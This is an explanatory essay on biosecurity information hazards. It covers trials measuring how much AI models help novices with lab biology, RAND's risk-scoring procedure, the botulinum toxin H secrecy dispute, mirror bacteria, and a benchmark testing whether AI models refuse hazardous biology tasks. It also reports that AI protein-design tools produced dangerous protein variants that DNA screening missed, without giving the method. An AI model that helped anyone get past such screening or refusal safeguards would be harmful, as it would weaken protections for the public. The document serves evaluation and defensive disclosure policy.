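A good plan is of little use to an attacker who lacks the skill to carry it out. In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a human protein. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The results favoured the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with so few people only a very large effect could have been.

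*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial so far, run by the research group Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Nobody received instructions for the tasks or any training beyond laboratory safety and a short course on using AI.

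Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

AI may have helped with individual tasks. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and significant. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In a combined analysis designed after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4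 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the researchers say the trial gives them "some confidence there was not a large effect" on completing all three tasks.

The internet-only group's results may be more informative about the effects of publication than the comparison with the AI group. Both groups could use public sources, so the comparison measured only what AI adds to them. More than half of the beginners in the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, a skill that experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Videos can show how healthy cells look and how to handle them, so some knowledge thought to require hands-on teaching is already public. But about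 93% of the internet-only group still failed to complete the core tasks, even though someone else had built and stocked the laboratory.

Hands-on skill may have been less of an obstacle than the low success rate suggested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. One of the core tasks began with a choice of materials, which participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) went on to succeed. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had tried a combination and method that could have worked, and the success rate among them was 41% (12 of 29).

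The AI models often gave bad advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so the trial is less reassuring about current models. It also weakens the general claim that information is not the obstacle, because many participants failed because they lacked a correct answer, before their manual skill could matter. However, the 41% figure is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

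### What harmless tasks leave out

Researchers use stand-in tasks because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a weapon, and any who succeeded would create the danger the trial was meant to measure. Hong and colleagues had participants make a virus that does not cause disease and that scientists use to carry genes into cells. In Gupta and colleagues' trial, nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

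In some ways, the laboratory trial was easier than an attacker's work would be. Participants did not have to buy equipment, obtain controlled materials, hide from the police or connect the separate tasks into one continuous process. Those who succeeded had therefore shown some useful skills, but not the ability to set up a laboratory and run a project.

Other features of the trial made the work harder. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, could not study at home, and could not ask anyone for help, even on an online forum. A determined attacker could spend years on the problem and recruit someone with training. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with basic university biology may also gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. They resemble the people to whom published information matters most, who can apply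 a finding but could not have discovered it. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that helped run the laboratory trial, calls for trials with experts but warns that suitable teams are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

Trials also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading AI models while it was running. Written tests are faster, but they are becoming less useful as AI improves. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of their questions no longer provide new information about what models can do. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions researchers consider most relevant to real risks.

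None of these experiments isolates the effect of publishing a particular dangerous result. To measure that, researchers would have to give the result to some novices but not others and compare how far they got. The computer exercise with the published paper did this almost by accident with a harmless finding, but doing it with a dangerous one would spread the information researchers were worried about. Editors and moderators will therefore have to keep estimating the effect of a disclosure from indirect evidence.

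### What specialists believe

Many specialists are worried despite the mixed results. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey in which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned over 100 experts on national security. Seventy percent of the experts believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, either already or within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less skilled groups and states.

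The survey measures opinion, and the 70% includes both people who think the risk has already risen and people who only expect it to. National security experts may also have no laboratory experience. But they may know about plots and programmes that trials cannot reproduce, and AI companies have reported suspected misuse of their own models. The companies' tests have not settled the question either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

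Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) overestimated both how far beginners could get with public information and how much AI would add. They estimated that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. METR says that several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk, although the later finding about bad AI advice is a reason not to lower them too far for newer models.

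According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely. On that view, the overall danger would grow by a much smaller factor than beginners' laboratory skill, which makes sense if novices pose only part of the threat and lack more than skill.

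## Judging whether a particular piece of information is too dangerous to share

Lewis and colleagues suggest several rules of thumb for estimating how dangerous a result would be. The rules are easiest to use as questions. Suppose a researcher has found a cheaper and more reliable way to grow the fictional Velm virus and is wondering whether to publish it.

### Six questions

The researcher should first consider what the method adds to widely available information. If an old textbook describes the same method, the only remaining concern is the attention hazard. Specialists may disagree even about how much a method adds. In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice reported a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Some critics thought the paper should never have been published because it might help someone modify smallpox in the same way. Another group at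 the same institution thought the result had been predictable and concluded that nobody should have done the experiment. If the result was predictable, the paper gave a skilled attacker little new information, though it could still have given an unskilled one the idea.

Dangerous projects usually need several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest piece to find matters most. Suppose an attacker must complete four steps, with a 90% chance of success at each of the first three and a 5% chance at the fourth. The chance of completing all four is about 3.6%. A paper that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this only to about 4%, but a paper that raises the chance at the hard step to 50% raises the total to about 36%. The second paper would matter less if one of the easy steps were also at 5%, because it would then raise the total only from about 0.2% to 2%.

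Lewis and colleagues consider a piece of information less hazardous when many other pieces of the dangerous method are missing. But the hazard can grow after publication, because the paper will still be public when somebody supplies the next piece. Two laboratories could each publish half of a method, each believing that nobody knew the other half.

Information can also replace money, skill or equipment, and it helps an attacker most when it replaces whatever they are short of. A cheaper way to grow Velm would help a poorly funded programme like al-Qaeda's more than a rich one like Aum Shinrikyo's, while advice on why cultures fail might have helped both.

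Whether an easily rediscovered fact is worth withholding also depends on who could use it. If only three skilled groups were interested in Velm, each with a 90% chance of working out the method unaided and a 10% chance of carrying out an attack once it had the method, publication would raise the expected number of attacks from 0.27 to 0.30. If 1,000 unskilled people were interested instead, each with a 1% chance of working out the method and a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding with it, publication would raise the expected number from 0.001 to 0.1. The second increase is about three times as large, even though each unskilled person who has the method is a thousand times less likely to succeed than a skilled group.

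The numbers are invented, and changing them can change the conclusion. If laboratory work is so hard that an unskilled person has a one-in-a-million chance of success, publication adds only about 0.001 attacks. The known cases also involve a handful of groups rather than a thousand individuals. Even this apparently simple judgement therefore depends on how much tacit knowledge matters, which is disputed.

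The researcher must also consider whether cheaper technology will make the method more dangerous. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University recommended framing such forecasts as if-then statements. The Velm researcher might decide, for example, to restrict the method if the necessary equipment falls below a certain price. A later restriction works only if the researcher still controls the information, which is a reason to release a little at first and more later.

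The last question is what defenders gain from publication. A vaccine maker could use the Velm method to produce more doses for less money, which may be a large benefit. But if only three companies make the vaccine, the researcher could tell them privately, so only the benefits that private sharing would miss count in favor of publication. Lewis and colleagues weigh such benefits against the worst outcome they think plausible but offer no formula for combining the answers.

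### RAND's forms and scores

Some specialists want a more formal procedure. One expert in *Anonymous answers*, a collection of biosecurity experts' views published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that people on government contracts must use an official guide to classify any new vulnerability they discover. The expert wants guidelines for researchers outside government too.

RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, has developed a procedure for its own research. Atanda and colleagues drew up its questions after a literature search and discussions with RAND experts, then tested them in a tabletop exercise and on real projects. The procedure covers information rather than materials or equipment, and the researchers warn that laboratories would need to adapt it.

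The lead researcher fills in the first form while drafting a proposal. It has ten questions and usually takes less than half an hour. The researcher first states whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new example of a known type, or make an existing hazard worse. If the answer is "yes" or "maybe", the researcher describes the information, the harm it could do, who might exploit it and how severe the harm would be. The researcher also proposes precautions and a plan for sharing the results, and describes the work's benefits, including any that are unrelated to the threat and that society would lose if the work stopped or the results stayed secret.

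The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026), written for research funders, includes a similar quick screen that lets them set aside low-risk proposals and concentrate on the rest. At publication, the organization was still developing its guidance for purely computational work.

If RAND approves the project, the team completes a second form, which has 16 questions and takes about an hour. It does this early in the work, once it has a better idea of what it might find. Four of the questions produce likelihood scores, from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). Another four produce consequence scores, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The consequence questions belong to a group about how well existing measures could prevent, detect, trace or limit misuse. The team repeats both forms at the end of the project, and managers compare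 the answers with the earlier ones.

To reach a recommendation, the team averages each set of four scores and converts the averages into "anchored" scores. The anchored scores locate a cell in a five-by-five matrix, and each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research; no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish the results without hazardous information such as methods or sensitive data |
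| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need to know them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The organisation's leaders make the decision, based mainly on the risk group but also on the written answers and the benefits. In novel, severe or difficult cases they can convene a review board of internal and external experts, but the board only advises them.

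### A worked example

Suppose a research centre wants to know how reliably a standard test detects Tarn mould, an invented fungus that ruins stored barley but does not make people ill. On the first form, the lead researcher answers "maybe" to the opening question, because the project might reveal which contaminated samples the test misses. Someone could use that information to sell spoiled barley or to damage a rival's stock. The harm would be mostly financial. The researcher offers to keep the detailed results on a restricted server.

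The researcher writes under benefits that the test's manufacturer could correct the fault and that grain stores would know to recheck their stock. An unrelated benefit would be a better estimate of how much barley goes to waste. The centre's leaders approve the project on condition that the team uses the restricted server.

Six weeks into the project, the team has found that the test misses one contaminated sample in twelve, and its data show what the missed samples have in common. The team now completes the second form. Because traders could make money from the information, the team considers misuse fairly likely and gives the four likelihood questions scores of 3, 4, 3 and 2, an average of 3. Grain stores have other ways to detect the mould and could limit the damage, so the team gives the consequence questions scores of 2, 3, 1 and 2, an average of 2.

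Both averages are whole numbers, so this example uses them as the anchored scores. Atanda and colleagues' sample case has the same scores, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, and falls into the intermediate group. The centre should therefore continue the research and publish the results without the methodology or the sensitive data. Readers would learn that the test misses about 8% of contaminated samples, but not how the team found this or what the missed samples have in common.

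At the end, the team fills in both forms again. If it has learned by then that the same fault affects a test for a much more harmful mould, it would have to raise its consequence scores, and the leaders might decide to share the results only with manufacturers and regulators. If nothing important has changed, the original recommendation stands.

### Where the scores mislead

The likelihood scores come from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a standard for American intelligence analysts that sorts probabilities into seven bands. Atanda and colleagues reduced these to five by merging the two lowest and the two highest. The resulting bands are much too wide for rare disasters. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), from the UK government, also uses a five-by-five matrix but divides the low probabilities more finely.

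| Likelihood score | RAND | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 20–45% | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 45–55% | 1–5% |
| 4 | 55–80% | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 80% | Above 25% |

On RAND's scale, the Tarn team's score of 3 means that misuse is about as likely as not. That is believable for fraud with barley, but hardly any route to a pandemic would be that likely. Nearly all the scenarios that most worry biosecurity researchers would get a likelihood score of 1.

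Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that a single likelihood band can include both a 0.01% and a 1% chance. Suppose two findings could each lead to an outbreak that kills a million people, with a 0.01% chance for the first and a 1% chance for the second. The expected number of deaths is 100 for the first and 10,000 for the second, but both would get a likelihood score of 1 and a consequence score of 5, which puts them in the same cell of the matrix. A third finding with a 15% chance, and 150,000 expected deaths, would also land in that cell.

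Atanda and colleagues worry that threats of little concern could end up in the intermediate group because their consequences would be severe. The opposite mistake, underrating a serious threat, is more dangerous. An organisation that relied on the matrix could make the same recommendation for a finding with 150,000 expected deaths as for a study of spoiled barley. The British bands would separate all three findings, though the lowest band includes both a 0.1% chance and a 0.0001% chance.

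For unlikely but severe events, Atanda and colleagues recommend extra care, which may include calculating the expected harm directly and comparing it with that of other such events. The calculation should count only the harm that disclosure adds. If the chance of a Velm attack that kills a million people is 1% with publication and 0.9% without it, publication adds 1,000 expected deaths, not 10,000. The estimate also needs a time period. The British government assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much faster.

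Averaging the scores can also hide one alarming answer among three reassuring ones, because scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 have the same average as four scores of 2. The consequence scores also depend on questions that many biologists cannot answer, such as how well the authorities could trace an attack. Atanda and colleagues accept "I don't know" as an answer and expect the organisation's leaders to examine this part more closely. But the leaders may not know either, and giving a guess a numerical score can make it seem more reliable than it is.

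### Researchers judging their own work

RAND's procedure begins with the researcher, the person who most wants the project to go ahead. Answering "no" to the opening question lets the researcher avoid most of the work on the first form. Managers must agree, but they have little information on which to decide. At the workshop, Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan biologist and a founding member of the American government's biosecurity advisory board, said that scientists are optimistic about the value of their research and often unaware of its risks. He had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, until he joined the board.

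Researchers may also exaggerate the danger. Lewis and colleagues note that people who want notoriety or citations can benefit from public alarm about a result. The temptation to exaggerate may be greatest for those whose job is to find threats, since an alarming discovery shows that their work matters.

Outsiders are more independent but know less about the work. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a research funder, said at the workshop that the people who build a system usually understand it best. He suggested that funders give researchers the tools and training to assess the risks of their own work. Imperiale also recommended red teaming, in which people try to think like an attacker. Neither remedy removes the conflict of interest, so an organisation could also ask someone unconnected with a project to check a random sample of the "no" answers.

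Using outside reviewers can also create problems. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, wrote a paper with Microsoft colleagues about weaknesses in DNA screening. According to the National Academies, he observed that the reviewers' opinions of the paper varied widely and reflected their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Diggans added that nobody could test the reviewers' fears without making the suspected weapons in a laboratory.

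Another speaker, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops AI models of proteins, said his company's reviewers had agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones. This instruction probably makes reviews more consistent, but it leaves out dangers that cheaper technology may create later. A company that wants to release a product also has an interest in leaving them out. Reviewers could instead assess present and future risks separately, and state what would have to change for each future risk to become real.

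### How far uncertainty justifies caution

Lewis and colleagues' rule that uncertainty usually calls for caution draws on a more general argument about unlikely disasters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the real probability is

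*P*(X) = *P*(X | A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X | not A) × *P*(not A).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is rather optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals.

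Ord and colleagues agree that uncertainty can lower a probability estimate as well as raise it, but reply that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Their argument therefore applies to risks with a very low estimated probability and very high stakes. When the estimate is 10%, similar doubts might raise it only to 10.001%, and when an argument implies that disaster is nearly certain, doubts about it lower the estimate. This is a good reason to distrust a confident claim that nobody could ever misuse a finding, but it does not mean that everyone who feels unsure should stay silent.

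A broader rule could justify withholding anything, because nobody can prove that a finding is harmless. The publication record suggests that the risk of an ordinary biology paper causing a pandemic through misuse is far below one in a million. If every paper carried that much risk, the many millions already published should have led to several such pandemics, but no known pandemic began that way. This record is only partly reassuring, because the necessary tools used to be rarer and more expensive.

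People who argue for withholding a finding because its risks are uncertain should have a specific reason for concern, such as a plausible way it could lead to mass harm, even if they can describe that reason only in private. If they count improbable harms, they should also count improbable benefits.

A second opinion can reduce doubt, though it can't remove it entirely. Suppose two independent arguments both put the risk at one in a billion, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the probability of catastrophe falls from about one in a million with one argument to about two in a billion with both. Arguments that share assumptions provide much less reassurance.

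Secrecy can make it harder to check whether information is dangerous. Another expert in 80,000 Hours' collection, who argues for limiting secrecy, found it surprisingly difficult at first even to define the problem. Caution can also prolong the uncertainty that prompted it. In 2013, scientists reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment was available, which, according to Lewis and colleagues, severely restricted the number of groups that could work on one. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked after all.

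## Choosing what to say, to whom and through which channel

The scientists who withheld the botulinum toxin's genetic sequence still described the toxin in a journal, naming it type H. Anyone with a worrying result can likewise choose how much to reveal, to whom and when.

### Between silence and full release

Suppose a laboratory discovers that pasteurizing milk sometimes fails to destroy the fictional Velm virus. The laboratory could publish everything, tell nobody, or do any of the following.

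| Option | What the laboratory would do | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract example | Teach students that a treatment may work on one virus and not another, without naming Velm | Dairies do not learn that they have a problem | A knowledgeable listener guesses the real case |
| General finding | Announce that the treatment is unreliable against Velm and recommend a longer one | Other scientists cannot check the claim | The announcement shows attackers where to look |
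| Results without methods | Publish how often the treatment failed, but not under which conditions | Nobody can repeat the work | A skilled reader works out the missing part |
| Managed access | Give the full data to researchers after checking who they are and why they want it | Somebody must pay for the checks, and applicants must wait | An approved user lies or is careless |
| Private briefing | Tell the regulator and the equipment makers everything | Nobody else can help or object | A recipient talks, or does nothing |

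The laboratory can combine these options. It could brief the equipment makers today, announce the general finding once they have adjusted their machines, and keep the full data under managed access.

A secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each of ten recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With 200 recipients, it is about 87%. Officials can leak too, and one member of the expert panel that advised Atanda and colleagues said that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even if it is meant only for people who need it.

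Redaction takes little effort, but officials cannot always require it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function Research of Concern* explains that the 1985 directive gave them no way to do so for fundamental research unless they invoked export controls. Authors can still leave details out voluntarily. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends agreeing in advance on criteria for redaction and delay, in consultation with publishers, funders and security agencies.

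Managed access costs more to run. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes it, with stricter conditions for riskier tools. Jamie Yassif, their colleague at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, told the workshop described by the National Academies that such systems will be expensive and that academics and small companies cannot afford them without government help. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, urged designers to be fair to scientists with fewer resources. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that some developers of biological AI models bypass journals and post their work on their own websites, where no editor can set conditions.

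Privacy rules give some idea of the burden of strict controls. Michelman (2026) reports in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* that the rules are also leading scientists to look for workarounds. If a workaround is less secure than the system it avoids, strict controls can make a leak more likely.

Lewis and colleagues describe a less demanding method, publishing without drawing attention to the danger. A scientist can leave a possible misuse unmentioned, or write in jargon that mainly specialists understand. They warn that this may offer less protection as science becomes more accessible. AI models have probably weakened that protection already, since they can explain jargon to anyone.

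### Helping defenders more than attackers

Lewis and colleagues recommend the form of disclosure that gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. Someone choosing how to disclose therefore needs to know who the defenders are, how many there are, and what information they need.

In the Velm example, thousands of dairies must act, too many to brief in secret, but they need the remedy more than the explanation. Telling them to heat milk for longer protects their customers without revealing the conditions under which the old treatment fails. The equipment makers do need to know those conditions, and there are few enough to tell privately. If the laboratory told nobody, an attacker who had already found the weakness could keep using it.

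Defenders sometimes receive too little information. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours complained that companies must judge whether the DNA sequences their customers order are dangerous, but the government tells them about only some of the sequences that worry it. The expert considered this the strongest argument against worrying about information hazards, because withholding the rest treats the people who screen DNA orders as untrustworthy. A company cannot stop an order that it does not know is dangerous, although a government could reply that each additional company given the full list is another place from which it could leak.

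### Botulinum toxin H

Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health found a new type of botulinum toxin, called toxin H, in a sample from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins against the seven established types. None of the available treatments seemed to work on toxin H.

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers about a botulinum toxin without its sequence, which the journal would normally have required. WKNO's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2013) reported that the editors thought the finding too important to delay and agreed to withhold the sequence until new treatments existed. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist they consulted, called the authors' restraint "responsible and prudent". Ronald Atlas,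 a bioweapons expert at the University of Louisville, agreed with the decision but worried that routinely withholding such information would slow the search for treatments.

Others would have preferred a delay. One of the journal's reviewers accepted that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the paper had little value without it. The reviewer advised the authors to wait a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publish everything. The health reporter Helen Branswell recounts that the virologist Ron Fouchier, whose influenza research had caused its own dispute over publication, also wondered why the authors had to publish so soon.

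More seriously, other laboratories could not check the claim. To test antitoxins, they needed either the sequence or the bacterium that made the toxin, and for a long time Arnon shared neither. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterium in 2011. Officials from several agencies asked again when they met Arnon in May 2012. That September, Michael Kurilla of the National Institutes of Health threatened in an email to "declare defeat" if the fruitless conversations continued. The CDC received the bacterium in January 2014.

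University researchers also asked without success. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School said that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnosis, because existing laboratory tests could not detect poisoning by this toxin. Rummel recalled that Arnon replied by suggesting a Google search for Iran and botulinum toxin. The editors said they had expected Arnon to share the data and the bacterium with reputable scientists, but had left this to Arnon's discretion.

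The journal's plan was also partly circular, because it would publish the sequence only once an antitoxin existed, and keeping it secret slowed the search for an antitoxin.

Once scientists at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin had the bacterium, they found that the antitoxin already in the government's stockpile neutralised the toxin. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported this in December, the same month government scientists published the sequence. The full study appeared online in June 2015 and in print in 2016. Its lead author, Susan Maslanka, told the infectious disease news service CIDRAP that the California team had used an older antitoxin. She guessed it might have been weaker, which would explain the different results.

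The original concern was exaggerated but not baseless. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), from the group that discovered the toxin, accepted in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* that existing antitoxin neutralises it, but less readily than it does a familiar type. Still, the CDC reached a reassuring answer less than a year after receiving the bacterium. If Arnon had handed it over at the May 2012 meeting and the work had gone at the same pace, the CDC would have had that answer by about April 2013, six months before the papers appeared.

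The public also received a false account of who had made the decision. The California department told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld, and later admitted this was wrong. An editorial in the journal said that a government committee had reviewed and approved the papers. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) replied for the federal health department that officials had never seen the manuscripts, had no power to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. The supposed approval made one scientist's plan look like the judgement of several agencies, which probably made it harder to challenge.

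Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the American government's biosecurity advisory board, thought the journal had been right to print the warning without the sequence, but he told scientists to share such material sooner. He said researchers could have received the sequence confidentially under a legal agreement, and a neutral third party could have held it so that the discoverers could not use secrecy to hold back competitors. He also suggested a sunset clause setting a date after which the information must become public. The California department replied that it rarely dealt with such discoveries and had chosen to proceed carefully because there was no immediate threat.

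Nobody is known to have misused the toxin, but this doesn't show that the secrecy prevented misuse. The case is more useful for deciding how to withhold information than whether to withhold it. Keeping the sequence from the public for a year would have done little harm if the laboratories able to test antitoxins had received the bacterium at the start.

### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

The Microsoft researchers who found the weakness in DNA screening software first told the people who could fix it. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for an October 2023 workshop when they found that AI protein-design software could produce versions of dangerous proteins that the screening programs did not reliably catch. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) recounts that an official from the US National Security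 Council came to the workshop, held up their paper and told them they probably did not want to distribute it.

The researchers took the advice. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that they followed the practice of software security, telling DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers about the problem and publishing only after companies had widely adopted the patches. They did not have to find every company themselves, because more than 40 already belonged to a consortium that works on screening.

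The team still had to decide what to tell everyone else. For weeks they consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted full transparency so that others could build on the work, and some wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, because the team wanted to prevent an attacker from reproducing it.

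The version that *Science* published in October 2025 has twelve authors, several of them from companies that make DNA or screening software. Its abstract, which Horvitz reproduces in *The Paraphrase Project*, states that the weakness existed and that the patches greatly improved detection. IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, holds the more sensitive data and code and sorts them into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

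Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The arrangement includes rules for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for transferring it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. It closely resembles what Keim had recommended ten years earlier, in that a third party holds the data and the data can eventually become public, though no date is fixed. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted tiered access to an information hazard.

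The system has limits. A committee can confirm that an applicant works at a university but cannot be sure what the applicant intends, and no agreement can retrieve a leaked file. Other organisations may struggle to copy a system that a very rich company paid for. But qualified scientists can at least apply to check the work, whereas in the botulinum case they had to persuade Arnon.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

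A private briefing works badly when many well-meaning people might cause harm. Lewis and colleagues write that after the mousepox experiment, the Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise do something similar with a contagious virus without considering the danger. Scientists who study mirror life had a similar problem.

Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Some laboratories had been working towards mirror cells, and others were developing related methods for legitimate purposes such as new drugs. In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had worked on mirror cells, and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*. They argued that mirror bacteria could do extraordinary harm to people, animals and plants, and that nobody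 should create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. A long technical report published alongside the article let other scientists check the reasoning.

Adamala and the other scientists thought that building mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away, and they wanted researchers, funders and governments to discuss limits before then. The long delay is a good reason for openness, because a malicious reader could not act on the warning soon, while scientists who had not heard it might spend the decade removing the technical obstacles. Without the warning, funders would also have had no reason to refuse such work.

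Publication still had drawbacks, because the idea is now permanently public and attackers may have longer to prepare if the technology arrives early. But the warning did start the discussion its authors wanted. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risks, and Atanda and colleagues listed mirror life among the emerging fields that RAND's disclosure procedure had to cover.

### Test scores without the questions

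Researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities have to decide how much of each test to publish. For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) wrote 107 tasks to test whether AI models decline dangerous biological work and accept legitimate work. In 46 of the tasks, the attached data conceal a hazard. The paper reports how often each system refused each kind of task and prints one example of each kind, but the researchers restrict access to the complete set.

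Companies and governments can use the percentages to compare systems without seeing the hazards. But the percentages can mislead, since a model that declined 45 of the 46 dangerous tasks would score about 98% even if the one it accepted was the worst. Publishing a score for each broad category of task would help, as long as the categories were not so narrow that they revealed a particular weakness. Even a single score carries some risk, because a ranking that helps companies see which safeguards need work also helps a malicious reader find the systems with the weakest ones.

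Test designers have another reason to keep questions private, even when the test is harmless. Once questions are online, people can look up the answers and AI developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public tests posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one test early. They kept the other because only a few of its questions could be found, and they asked participants not to look at the answers.

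However, secrecy makes a test harder to check. If a paper includes only two sample questions, readers cannot tell whether the other 105 are realistic or whether the designers marked the answers correctly. Independent experts could examine the whole set under a confidentiality agreement and publish their opinion of its quality.

### Warning officials and journalists

Scientists often need someone else to act on a danger, so they must decide whom to tell. An expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours asks whether the information is needed to prompt action, whether the recipient has the power to act, and whether the recipient can be discreet. If any answer is no, the expert thinks hard about whether to speak and often consults trusted colleagues first. The expert also says nobody should share such information to look clever, important or provocative.

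In the Velm example, a warning to the dairy regulator has a clear purpose because the regulator, unlike the host of a popular podcast, can change the rules on heating milk. A podcast might still be useful if the regulator had ignored the problem for a year and public pressure was the only way left to change the rules, but the laboratory would then need to say only that the treatment was unreliable and that a better one existed.

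Even a discreet official may have to release documents. Arnon worried that anyone could request the toxin's sequence under California's Public Records Act, and told the journal's editors that the team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information. It is safer not to send the detail at first. A scientist can describe the problem in general terms, ask what the agency can protect, and then give the rest only to the people who will work on the problem.

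Another expert adjusts the content to the audience. National security professionals may get a detailed, factual account and the wider biosecurity community a more general one. It may be best not to discuss deliberate misuse with the public at all. A newspaper could report that a milk treatment was less reliable than regulators had believed, that a longer treatment works, and that dairies are adopting it. Readers would learn what they needed without hearing that someone might use Velm as a weapon. Leaving out deliberate misuse does not work for every danger, because voters who never hear about it have little reason to pay for defences against it.

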